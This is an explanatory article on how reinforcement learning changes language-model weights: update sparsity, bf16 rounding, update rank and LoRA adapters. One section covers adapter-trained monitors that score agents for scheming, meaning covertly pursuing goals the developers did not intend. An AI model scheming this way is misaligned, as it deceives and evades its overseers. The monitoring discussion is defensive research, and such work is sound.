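# Sparse and low-rank weight changes in reinforcement learning of language models, and what they mean for training monitors with adapters

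## Weight updates, adapters and monitors: the background

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. Developers use it late in a large language model's training, after the model has learned to predict text, to improve its mathematics and programming and to shape how it behaves toward users. The model writes an answer, which a program or a second model scores, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

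Reinforcement learning can greatly change a model's behaviour while its stored weights appear to change surprisingly little. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had effectively the same stored value. In *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab trained a model with eight billion weights on mathematics problems, first letting every weight change and then training only a small add-on called an adapter. Even the smallest adapter reached the same accuracy, within experimental noise.

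An adapter of this kind normally changes every weight in the matrices it modifies, so it cannot be copying the sparse pattern that Mukherjee and colleagues saw. There must be another reason why such a small add-on is enough for reinforcement learning.

### Weights and weight updates

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of that computation is matrix multiplication, in which the model multiplies a list of numbers x by a weight matrix W and passes the result Wx to the next operation. The entries of these matrices are the model's weights.

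Most current language models are transformers, whose weight matrices sit in a stack of layers. Each layer of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has six matrices (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*). Four belong to the attention part, which moves information between tokens. The other two form the feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each token separately.

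The weight update, ΔW, is a weight matrix after training minus the same matrix before training. Update sparsity is the share of a model's weights whose stored value is the same before and after training. A sparse update does not make the model itself sparse, because a matrix with no zeros before training will usually have none afterward.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to adjust a pretrained model. The trainers collect prompts together with the answers they want, and the model learns to reproduce those answers token by token. Training raises this quantity, summed over all tokens of the answer:

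log P(token | prompt, earlier tokens of the answer)

At each step, the training software computes a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the quantity being maximized fastest, and moves the weights a short distance in that direction, set by the learning rate. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates the effect of SFT with the question "What is the capital of France?" A pretrained model may respond with more questions about capitals, because that continues the pattern. After SFT, it answers that the capital is Paris. Each token of the target answer provides a separate training signal, so the model can learn a good deal from one long text.

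### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the trainers supply only a score, called the reward. An episode is one sampled answer or task attempt together with its reward.

Policy gradient methods start from the same kind of gradient that SFT uses, the one that would make the sampled answer more likely, and multiply it by a number:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log P(answer | prompt)

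The advantage, A, is how much better the episode's reward was than a baseline. The update makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. If A is zero, it has no effect. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the sampled answer makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average gradient. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second large model to predict the baseline. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, does not need this model because it samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another.

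Suppose the prompt is a mathematics problem and the model writes eight answers. A program compares each final result with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. When a program checks the answers like this, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If three answers are correct, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625 and each wrong one has an advantage of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The advantages sum to zero, since 3 × 0.625 = 5 × 0.375 = 1.875.

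Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage, so if a solution is wrong, its sound first half is penalized too. The software adds up the eight weighted gradients, combines them with those from other prompts, and uses the total to update the weights. According to Thinking Machines Lab, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Zero learned from 32 questions with 16 answers each at every step. Standard GRPO also has a clipping rule, which stops an answer from contributing to the update once its probability has moved far enough. It often includes a KL penalty as well, which discourages the model from drifting away from its starting version.

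The original form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With k correct answers out of G, that standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). For groups of eight, the values are as follows.

| Correct answers | Mean reward | Centred advantage, right / wrong | Standard deviation | Advantage after division, right / wrong |
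|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | +0.875 / −0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | +0.625 / −0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 / −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 0.5 | +1 / −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 / −0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticises the division for giving extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never solves, and its variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, makes the same criticism, describing the division as favouring prompts that are almost decided. In the last column, for example, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct answer in an even split.

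Bay and Yearick proved that, when advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, a group's update equals that standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the right answers and that of the wrong ones. If this difference is of similar size in both groups, a group with one success in eight therefore produces a smaller update than an evenly split group, even though its one right answer has a larger advantage. The difference is multiplied by 0.33 in the first group and 0.50 in the second. Without the division, these factors are squared, to 0.11 and 0.25, so the division makes lopsided groups count for more than they otherwise would. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a reason to keep the division, which is that a hard problem with a single success may be a particularly good one to learn from. Thinking Machines Lab used centred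 advantages without division, as does the example of +0.625 and −0.375.

When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every answer has zero advantage and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates.

### Rank and LoRA

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. Multiplying one column of numbers by one row gives a matrix of rank 1, because every row of the result is a multiple of that single row. A sum of r such products has rank at most r. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have any rank up to 4,096.

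Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into rank-1 pieces at right angles to one another, each with a strength called its singular value. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. In a pretrained weight matrix, the pieces with the largest singular values give the principal directions, where the matrix acts most strongly. Rank counts small singular values the same as large ones, so a matrix with singular values 10 and 0.001 has rank 2 even though a rank-1 matrix reproduces nearly all of it.

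At Microsoft, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, built a limit on rank into the training method itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is now the most widely used kind of adapter. It replaces a weight matrix W with

W' = W + (α/r)BA

W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B. If W maps d_in numbers to d_out numbers, then A is an r × d_in matrix and B is a d_out × r matrix. The trainers choose the rank r and the constant α. Dividing by r keeps the best learning rate roughly the same across ranks, at least in short training runs. A starts with random numbers and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

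A rank-r adapter has r(d_in + d_out) trainable weights for each d_in by d_out matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights. Its adapter has 8,192 at rank 1, or one for every 2,048 in the matrix, and 131,072 at rank 16, which is still under 1%.

After training, an engineer can keep the adapter as a separate file or add (α/r)BA to W, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. Hu and colleagues adapted two of the attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred adapted versions and one copy of the base model therefore takes about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned versions.

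### Sparse, low-rank and low-information

People discussing these results often conflate the claims that the updates are sparse, that they are low-rank, and that training carries little information. Two small matrices are enough to show that sparsity and low rank are different properties.

```
D =  1 0 0 0        J =  1 1 1 1
     0 1 0 0             1 1 1 1
     0 0 1 0             1 1 1 1
     0 0 0 1             1 1 1 1
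```

As a weight update, D changes 4 of 16 weights, so its sparsity is 75%, but its rank is 4, the highest possible, because no row is a combination of the others. J changes all 16 weights and has rank 1, because every row is the same. The contrast grows with matrix size. A diagonal update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can leave 99.98% of the weights unchanged and still have full rank, while a rank-1 adapter with no zeros in its column or row changes all 16.8 million. An update can therefore be both sparse and nearly full-rank, which is how Mukherjee and colleagues describe the updates they measured.

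You can't necessarily tell how much information a model learned in training from the sparsity or rank of its weight update. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two fixed matrices of random numbers is added to W. Either update would be dense and full-rank, but the model would have learned only one bit. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a policy gradient episode also provides only about one bit, since the reward enters the update solely through the advantage.

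These differences matter a lot when choosing an adapter. If full fine-tuning produced low-rank updates, LoRA could reproduce the same ΔW. Sparsity would not help LoRA in this way, but would favour training only a selected subset of the original weights. If the training signal contains little information, an adapter may have enough capacity for everything the model learns, even if its ΔW looks nothing like the one from full fine-tuning.

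This last possibility fits the two opening findings best, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that an adapter with enough capacity may still learn less than full fine-tuning from the same number of examples, which is why its researchers compared the two. LoRA's success also does not confirm the idea that Hu and colleagues started from, that the change in weights during fine-tuning has a low "intrinsic rank". LoRA can produce only low-rank updates, so its success shows that some low-rank update was good enough, but full fine-tuning may have found a quite different update. The two models may also behave differently on other tasks, even if they score equally on a mathematics test.

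### Monitors

A monitor is a model that reads another model's output or actions and scores how suspicious or harmful they are. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studies monitors that look for scheming in agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. An agent is scheming when it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

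The usual measure of a monitor's quality is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a monitor gives two bad cases scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC covers all alarm thresholds, which makes it convenient for comparing monitors. But a monitor in daily use must raise very few false alarms, and two monitors with equal AUC may differ sharply in how many bad cases they catch under that limit.

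Monitors process a lot of text, so the main reason to fine-tune a small model for the job is to keep running costs down. In *training deliberative monitors for black box scheming*, a LessWrong post, the best result came from Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning. On six datasets outside its training distribution, it outperformed the smaller frontier models, which were only prompted. Larger frontier models cost substantially more to run.

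Freezing the base model also suits a team that has tested a model, trusts it and may not want to change its weights. A separate adapter leaves the original file unchanged, which anyone can check by comparing copies, and removing the adapter restores the tested model. After a merge, subtracting the adapter recovers W in theory, but rounding can leave small differences, so keeping a clean copy is safer. One server can also hold a single base model with many adapters, and use the same weights for ordinary work without an adapter and for monitoring with one. The team still has to test the monitor afresh, even though the base weights are frozen, because the adapter can alter any output while it is attached.

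## How many weights reinforcement learning changes, and how rounding affects the count

To measure update sparsity, Mukherjee and colleagues compared a model's weights before training, θ⁰, with those after it, θ¹. For a model with n weights, they define

sparsity = 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / n

where ‖·‖₀ is the number of entries that are not zero. They treated two weights as equal if they differed by at most 10⁻⁵ (0.00001), to allow for the limited precision of bf16, the 16-bit format in which all these models store their weights.

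Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of weights unchanged across the ten pairs of released models in the paper's main table. Another model, in the appendix, falls below that range at 53.2%. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, 86.0% of weights were unchanged after about 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the three models where the paper measured it.

The ten pairs cover seven training methods, but only four pairs come from methods such as PPO and GRPO, in which the model writes new answers during training. The other six come from preference methods. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), compares two existing answers, one marked as better, and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. If reinforcement learning means only training on newly written answers, the range is 68.5% to 86.0%.

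Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights. The one exception was layer normalization, a small set of rescaling weights that hardly changed.

### Retraining only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues call the set of changed weights a subnetwork, and they tested whether training it alone is enough. After a full training run, they recorded which weights had changed. They then retrained the starting model on the same data with the same settings, but set the gradient of every weight outside the subnetwork to zero. They did this once with DPO and once with PRIME, a method that samples fresh answers and also rewards intermediate steps.

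The retrained models did at least as well as the fully trained ones. With DPO, the average score over five reasoning tests was 41.9, compared with 40.3 after full training. With PRIME, the score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 72.2, compared with 69.8, and most of the gain came from the hardest problems. The retrained models' weights were also close to those of the fully trained models. At the tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the two DPO models agreed on 94.0% of their weights and the two PRIME models on 90.5%. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, both pairs agreed on all their weights.

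These percentages are high partly because the two models had to agree outside the subnetwork, where full training left the weights unchanged and the second run could not change them. If the subnetworks were about as large as those in the released DPO and PRIME models (18.6% and 23.0% of the weights), the two DPO models disagreed on about a third of the weights that could differ (6.0 of 18.6 percentage points), and the two PRIME models on about two fifths (9.5 of 23.0).

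The 100% figure depends on how far full training moved the weights. Both experiments used a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate in one step, so it would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move 10⁻⁴. Mukherjee and colleagues also report the share of unchanged weights at several tolerances, and for some models that share varies greatly with the tolerance.

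| Released model | Method | Unchanged at 10⁻⁸ | at 10⁻⁶ | at 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | 68.1% | 68.1% | 68.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | 76.0% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | PPO | 52.5% | 53.2% | 80.8% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO (a preference method) | 71.8% | 73.1% | 96.0% |

The highest figure in the headline range, 96.0%, is for the Eurus model. In that model, 28.2% of the weights changed by more than 10⁻⁸, but only 4.0% changed by more than the 10⁻⁵ tolerance, so about six in seven of the changed weights moved by less than the tolerance. In DeepSeek-Math, nearly all the changes were larger than 10⁻⁵. The table's largest tolerance is 10⁻⁵, so it doesn't show the share of weights that full training moved by less than 10⁻⁴, which is the baseline for the 100% figure. If that share is close to 100%, the untrained model would pass the same test.

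The equal scores are better evidence, because they show that the subnetwork was sufficient for these tasks. But the experiment has no control that trains a random set of weights of the same size, so a random set might have worked as well.

### Overlap between runs, and the search for a cause

If reinforcement learning tends to change a particular subnetwork of a pretrained model, different runs should change the same one. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model twice with DPO, changing only the random seed. Each run changed 36.7% of the weights. If the changed weights were independent, uniformly random selections, 36.7% of those changed in one run would also have changed in the other. The actual overlap was about 60%.

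They repeated the comparison with different training data, and then with a different seed, data and method together. The runs changed different numbers of weights, so the overlap depends on which run is the reference.

| What differed between the runs | Share of run 1's changed weights that run 2 also changed (by chance) | Share of run 2's changed weights that run 1 also changed (by chance) |
|---|---|---|
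| Seed | 60.5% (36.7%) | 60.6% (36.7%) |
| Data | 26.7% (14.6%) | 67.1% (36.7%) |
| Seed, data and method (DPO, then PRIME) | 59.1% (23.0%) | 33.2% (12.9%) |

The overlap is 1.6 to 2.6 times what chance would give, but clearly less than a fixed set of weights would give.

The KL penalty explains little of the sparsity, since a GRPO run left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. A preceding round of SFT is not necessary either, since R1-Zero had none and its update was still sparse. Longer training does reduce sparsity, but in a PRIME run sparsity levelled off at around 80%.

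The researchers attribute the difference in how many weights change to whether the training texts resemble what the model would write anyway. SFT normally uses texts from elsewhere, but when they used it to train a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on unfamiliar answers left only 6.8% and 7.7% of the weights unchanged in two models. Intuitively, a model needs little adjustment to learn from a text to which it already gives a high probability.

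This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is confounded because it relies partly on released models, whose developers chose different learning rates and trained for different lengths of time. One of the dense DPO examples, the open 7-billion-weight model Zephyr, is also in doubt. *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured the released DPO and reinforcement learning stages of several models of this size, including Zephyr, and found at least 26% of the weights unchanged in every one. The two measurements of Zephyr may have used different starting checkpoints.

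### How bf16 hides small changes

A bf16 number has one bit for the sign, eight bits for the power of two, and seven bits (the mantissa) for the position between that power of two and the next. Seven bits give 128 positions, so the format has 128 evenly spaced values from 0.5 up to 1, another 128 from 0.25 up to 0.5, and so on. The gap between neighboring values is wider for larger numbers, but it is always between 1/256 and 1/128 of the number itself.

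Storing a number in bf16 rounds it to the nearest value the format can represent, so a change disappears if it is smaller than half the gap between neighboring values. Singh (2026) states in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* that rounding always removes a change to a weight w if it is smaller than |w|/512, and removes changes of up to |w|/256 for some weights.

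Reinforcement learning often changes weights by less than that. Nearly all language-model training uses the optimizer Adam or a close variant, which divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. A weight whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore moves by about the learning rate at each step, whether the gradient is large or small. Learning rates for reinforcement learning are commonly around 10⁻⁶. The following example shows how steps of that size affect two weights that both start exactly on a bf16 value.

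| | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest bf16 value | 0.5 | 0.010010 |
| Next bf16 value above it | 0.503906 | 0.010071 |
| Half the gap | 0.001953 | 0.0000305 |
| Upward steps of 10⁻⁶ before the stored value moves | about 1,950 | about 31 |

(Going down from 0.5 takes only half as many steps, because the values just below 0.5 are twice as close together.)

The steps can add up only if the software keeps track of them. In mixed-precision training, it keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, adds each step to that copy, and makes a fresh bf16 copy for the heavy computation. The 32-bit format has 23 mantissa bits, so its gap just above 0.5 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and a step of 10⁻⁶ is easily large enough to change the stored value. After 31 upward steps, the bf16 copy of the smaller weight moves to its next value. Without a master copy, the software adds each step directly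 to the bf16 weight and rounds the result, so the weight of 0.5 would still be 0.5 after a million steps.

Some training software keeps no master copy of the weights, so updates that are rounded away are lost. Singh examined 12 open codebases for training robot-control models and found that nine had a default or documented recipe that trains without a master copy. In one comparison on a simulated manipulation benchmark, at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, a model trained without the copy succeeded in 5.1% of attempts, while the same model trained with it succeeded in 80.9%. At a learning rate ten times higher, the success rates were 89.0% without the copy and 97.7% with it. The training loss fell in all these runs, so it did not reveal the problem.

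Rounding to bf16 is less likely to erase updates to LoRA adapters, because their weights start at or near zero, where bf16 values are close together, and trainers use much higher learning rates for them. The default rates in the codebases that Singh examined are 2 to 5 × 10⁻⁴, and steps of that size are not lost to rounding. Singh did not measure smaller steps.

Training without a master copy also produces sparse updates when no reinforcement learning is involved. Shiromani trained a small Qwen model this way with SFT and with DPO. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 99% of the weights could never move. The share was 90% to 91% at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 36% to 46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found the same effect by accident. When the weights were stored in bf16, 77% to 98% of them never changed during fine-tuning. Altaf discarded those runs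 and repeated the training with 32-bit weights, which left no more than about 0.001% unchanged.

### Changes in a single step

The most detailed measurements come from engineers trying to reduce how much data they send between machines. Large reinforcement learning systems train the model on one group of machines and generate its answers on another, so they must keep copying new weights across. Each copy of a model with 32 billion weights is 62 gigabytes, and sending it took an average of 14 minutes in one system spread over distant sites. If most bf16 values stay the same, the trainer only has to send the ones that changed.

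Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights using GRPO for 400 steps, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and with 32-bit master copies of the weights. On average, about 99% of the bf16 values did not change from one step to the next, and more than 98% stayed the same even in the steps that changed the most values. Yet about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at every step. This counts against Mukherjee and colleagues' description of their own results, in which unchanged weights received no gradient or gradients that cancelled out.

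The sizes of the weights account for nearly all of this. At that learning rate, a single step is usually too small to change the rounded value of any weight larger than about 0.0008. In the five models, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights are larger than that, and the median weight is between 0.010 and 0.018. Many of the remaining weights also don't change, because their gradient keeps changing sign or because the master copy is in the middle of its rounding interval.

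Hu, Zhao and colleagues (*SparseRL-Sync*, 2026) trained a model with 30 billion weights using GRPO and counted the changes after rounding the same weights to different formats.

| Number format | Mantissa bits | Weights whose value changes in one step |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 (16-bit) | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

The training is the same in every row, so rounding alone reduces the number of changed weights from nearly all of them to fewer than one in a thousand. The bf16 figure was 0.60% to 0.70% across five kinds of reinforcement learning, and below about 2% in four models with 8 to 671 billion weights. The changes were again spread out, with only 5% to 6% of the weight matrices and other arrays unchanged in a given step.

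Sending only the changed values gives the receiving machines exactly the same bf16 weights as sending every value. Miahi and Belilovsky used this method to cut the transfer for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 gigabytes to 140 megabytes.

### Changes over a whole run

Mukherjee and colleagues found that 68.5% to 96.0% of weights were unchanged, but they compared models before and after an entire run, so their result is not comparable with a figure of 99% unchanged per step. The master copies of the weights keep accumulating small updates, so more weights round to a different bf16 value as training goes on.

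Mukherjee and colleagues compared 21 successive checkpoints of a PRIME run and found that about 7% of the weights changed between one checkpoint and the next. If each interval had changed a fresh random 7%, about 77% of the weights would have changed at least once over the 20 intervals (1 − 0.93²⁰). Only about 28% did, so the same weights were changing repeatedly. That 28% includes the 8% of all the weights that changed at some point but ended at their starting values.

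Hu, Zhao and colleagues also saw this from step to step. By the tenth step, 72% to 77% of the weights that changed in a typical matrix had already changed in an earlier step. Chance would give at most about 6%, because ten steps that each change 0.6% of the weights can change no more than 6% in total.

For whole runs, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test designed for bf16. They call a weight unchanged if

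|ŵ − w| ≤ 0.001 × max(|w|, |ŵ|)

where w and ŵ are its values before and after training. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than 1/256 of the larger one, or about 0.39%. A pair can therefore pass this test only if the stored values are identical.

A fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ does not have this property. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, moving past more than a hundred bf16 values, yet the fixed tolerance counts it as unchanged. The problem disappears for weights above about 0.002, because neighbouring bf16 values there are more than 10⁻⁵ apart. For models stored in bf16, the fixed tolerance can therefore only inflate the share of weights counted as unchanged, by missing changes to small weights. This is why the Eurus figure rose from 71.8% to 96.0% as the tolerance grew.

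With the stricter test, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left between 0.6% and 18.8% unchanged. Some of their comparisons share a starting model or belong to the same pipeline.

| Starting model | Training | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT (Klear-Reasoner) | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO | 69.5% |
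| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT (UniReason) | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | GRPO (UniReason) | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | five separate reinforcement learning runs | 36.3% to 53.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 91.7% |

The UniReason pair is the most useful, because the two models start from the same weights and reach similar scores in mathematics. The better test still clearly shows a gap between SFT and reinforcement learning, although the lower end of the range is well below the earlier study's 68.5%. The lowest figures come from a small model that NVIDIA trained for more than 3,000 steps on a broad mix of tasks, so the steady 80% that Mukherjee and colleagues saw in one PRIME run is not a lower limit for reinforcement learning in general.

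Part of the gap probably comes from the learning rate. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, developers typically use smaller rates for reinforcement learning than for SFT because large policy updates make reinforcement learning unstable. In their GRPO experiments, training broke down at rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in reinforcement learning, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

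Storing the weights in 32 bits has the same effect. Both groups cite *RL's Razor* (2025), in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal traced the sparsity to bf16 and found that it disappeared in 32-bit training. They also reported that the model performed equally well either way, but Singh points out that they gave no numbers for this.

Shiromani tested the role of rounding most directly, using the released DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developers published the full recipe. In the released model, 47.9% of the weights are identical to those before DPO. Shiromani reran the recipe twice with 32-bit master copies of the weights, using a different data order each time, and then rounded the results to bf16. In these runs, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were identical to those before DPO. Ordinary training followed by rounding therefore reproduces the released model's sparsity almost exactly.

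### A preferred subnetwork or small changes everywhere

In 32-bit numbers, reinforcement learning changes practically every weight at every step. How many of these changes are visible depends on the number format, the learning rate and the length of training. The measurements give little support to the original view that reinforcement learning changes only a fraction of the weights. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, likewise found many tiny shifts and no distinct subnetwork.

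Rounding affects the model itself as well as the count of changed weights. The model computes its answers with the bf16 weights, so a change that exists only in the master copy has no effect on its behaviour until it crosses a rounding boundary. In that sense, the finished model does differ from its predecessor in only a minority of its weights. The changes that rounding removes also seem to matter little by the end of training. Shiromani measured how strongly the update affects the model's predictions, relative to a random update of the same size, and rounding the two repeated runs to bf16 shifted this measure by only 3%.

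Zhu and colleagues stress that small steps alone do not explain the sparsity either. The software they used keeps 32-bit copies of the weights, so small steps in one direction would add up until the stored value changed. If every step moved a weight by 10⁻⁶ in the same direction, the weight would move by 0.008 over 8,000 steps, roughly the length of R1-Zero's training. That is enough to change the stored value of any weight smaller than about 2. Nearly all weights are far smaller than that, yet 86% of R1-Zero's counted as unchanged, so for most weights the steps must largely cancel out.

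The visible changes repeatedly occur in the same places, which is the part of the preferred-subnetwork idea that remains. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, using different data and variants of reinforcement learning. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In one layer they examined closely, this ratio was 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along certain rows and columns. In a training run of their own, the stripes appeared early and stayed in place as more weights changed.

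They conclude that the pretrained model steers updates toward particular regions, and that rounding makes this bias look like sparsity by hiding the smaller changes elsewhere. They explain this with a theory about the principal directions of the weight matrices.

Rounding is a simpler explanation for at least some of the overlap. Both groups calculated their chance levels as if every weight in the matrix or model were equally likely to change, but a small weight needs a much smaller update than a large one before its stored value changes. Two runs that updated every weight by the same amount, in unrelated directions, would still both change mostly small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights were more likely than average to change.

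A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that in each run, each weight in the smaller half has a 66% chance of changing and each weight in the larger half has a 7% chance, independently of the other run. Then 36.5% of the weights change per run, and 22.0% change in both. The overlap is 22.0/36.5, or about 60%, which matches what Mukherjee and colleagues found for two seeds, even though the example has no preferred subnetwork beyond the sizes of the weights. The real probabilities may be quite different. The same reasoning applies to the recurring changes from step to step, since a tiny weight can cross a rounding boundary at almost every step and a weight next to a boundary can flip back and forth.

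Zhu and colleagues also ran an experiment meant to show that the structure of the pretrained model causes the pattern. In two layers of a 4-billion-weight model, they rotated some of the weight matrices, or reordered parts of them, without changing either layer's output. They then trained the altered model and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from training the unaltered model. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers and stayed high in all the others. This shows that the pattern depends on the particular arrangement of numbers in the matrices, not on the function they compute. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small, so the result fits the simpler explanation too. Calculating the chance level separately for weights of similar size would help distinguish the two explanations.

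Either way, the overlap is too low to offer an easy shortcut for training. Nobody knows a run's subnetwork until the run is over, so Mukherjee and colleagues suggest finding part of it with a method that takes less compute, such as DPO, and reusing it in one that takes more. In their comparison, DPO changed only 33.2% of the weights that PRIME changed.

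## The rank and direction of the updates

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had close to the maximum possible rank. Updates to the weight matrices averaged 99.4% of the maximum in a model trained with GRPO, and 99.2% to 99.8% in three models trained with other methods. Two other results seem to contradict this. Thinking Machines Lab matched full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping only the strongest direction of each matrix's update from full fine-tuning recovered over 99% of the gain in reasoning.

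These results can all be true because counting an update's directions includes weak and strong ones equally, while a model's test score may depend on only a few of them.

### How researchers measure rank

The exact rank of an update is rarely informative for a fully fine-tuned model. Even slight noise makes every singular value positive, so almost every update has full rank. Researchers therefore use measures that account for the size of the singular values. Some use a direction's energy, the square of its singular value.

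- The threshold count is the number of singular values that are at least some fraction, such as 1%, of the largest.
- The 90% energy rank is the smallest number of directions that together hold 90% of the total energy.
- The entropy-based effective rank is exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ), where qᵢ is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of them all. If r singular values are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly r.
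- The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction.

Suppose an update to a 500 by 500 matrix has one strong direction with a singular value of 80, and noise gives each of the other 499 directions a singular value of 1. (Real noise would spread these values over a range.) The update's energy is the sum of its squared singular values, so the strong direction holds 6,400 of the 6,899 units, or 93%.

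| Measure | Rank of the example, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Exact rank | 500 |
| Threshold count at 1% of the largest | 500 |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 316 |
| Threshold count at 10% of the largest | 1 |
| 90% energy rank | 1 |
| Stable rank | 1.08 |

This update has either full rank or a rank of about 1, depending on the measure. Mukherjee and colleagues did not state their threshold for counting singular values. Altaf points out that the usual default depends only on the precision of the number format and is well below 1%. Their rank figures of over 99% are therefore compatible with a dominant direction, and rounding to bf16 may have added many of the tiny singular values they counted.

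### Comparing updates with noise

Altaf argues that a rank measure means little until one knows its value for pure noise. His noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. He fine-tuned a Qwen model with half a billion weights, first with SFT on 10,000 instruction examples and then with DPO. The table gives each measure as a percentage of the maximum rank.

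| | SFT update | DPO update | Pretrained weights | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count at 1% | 97.3% | 96.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Entropy-based effective rank | 81.6% | 81.0% | 84.6% | 92.8% |
| 90% energy rank | 54.1% | 53.6% | 59.0% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | 9.7% | 5.3% | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| *Energy in the strongest direction* | 4.2% | 5.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% |

The SFT update has a stable rank 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Its threshold count is also clearly lower at a cutoff of 10% (79% against 96%). At a looser cutoff the counts were closer (97% against 99.6%), which initially led Altaf to think that fine-tuning looks almost like noise. The updates have a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The tail holds most of the energy, so these updates are much less concentrated than the made-up example.

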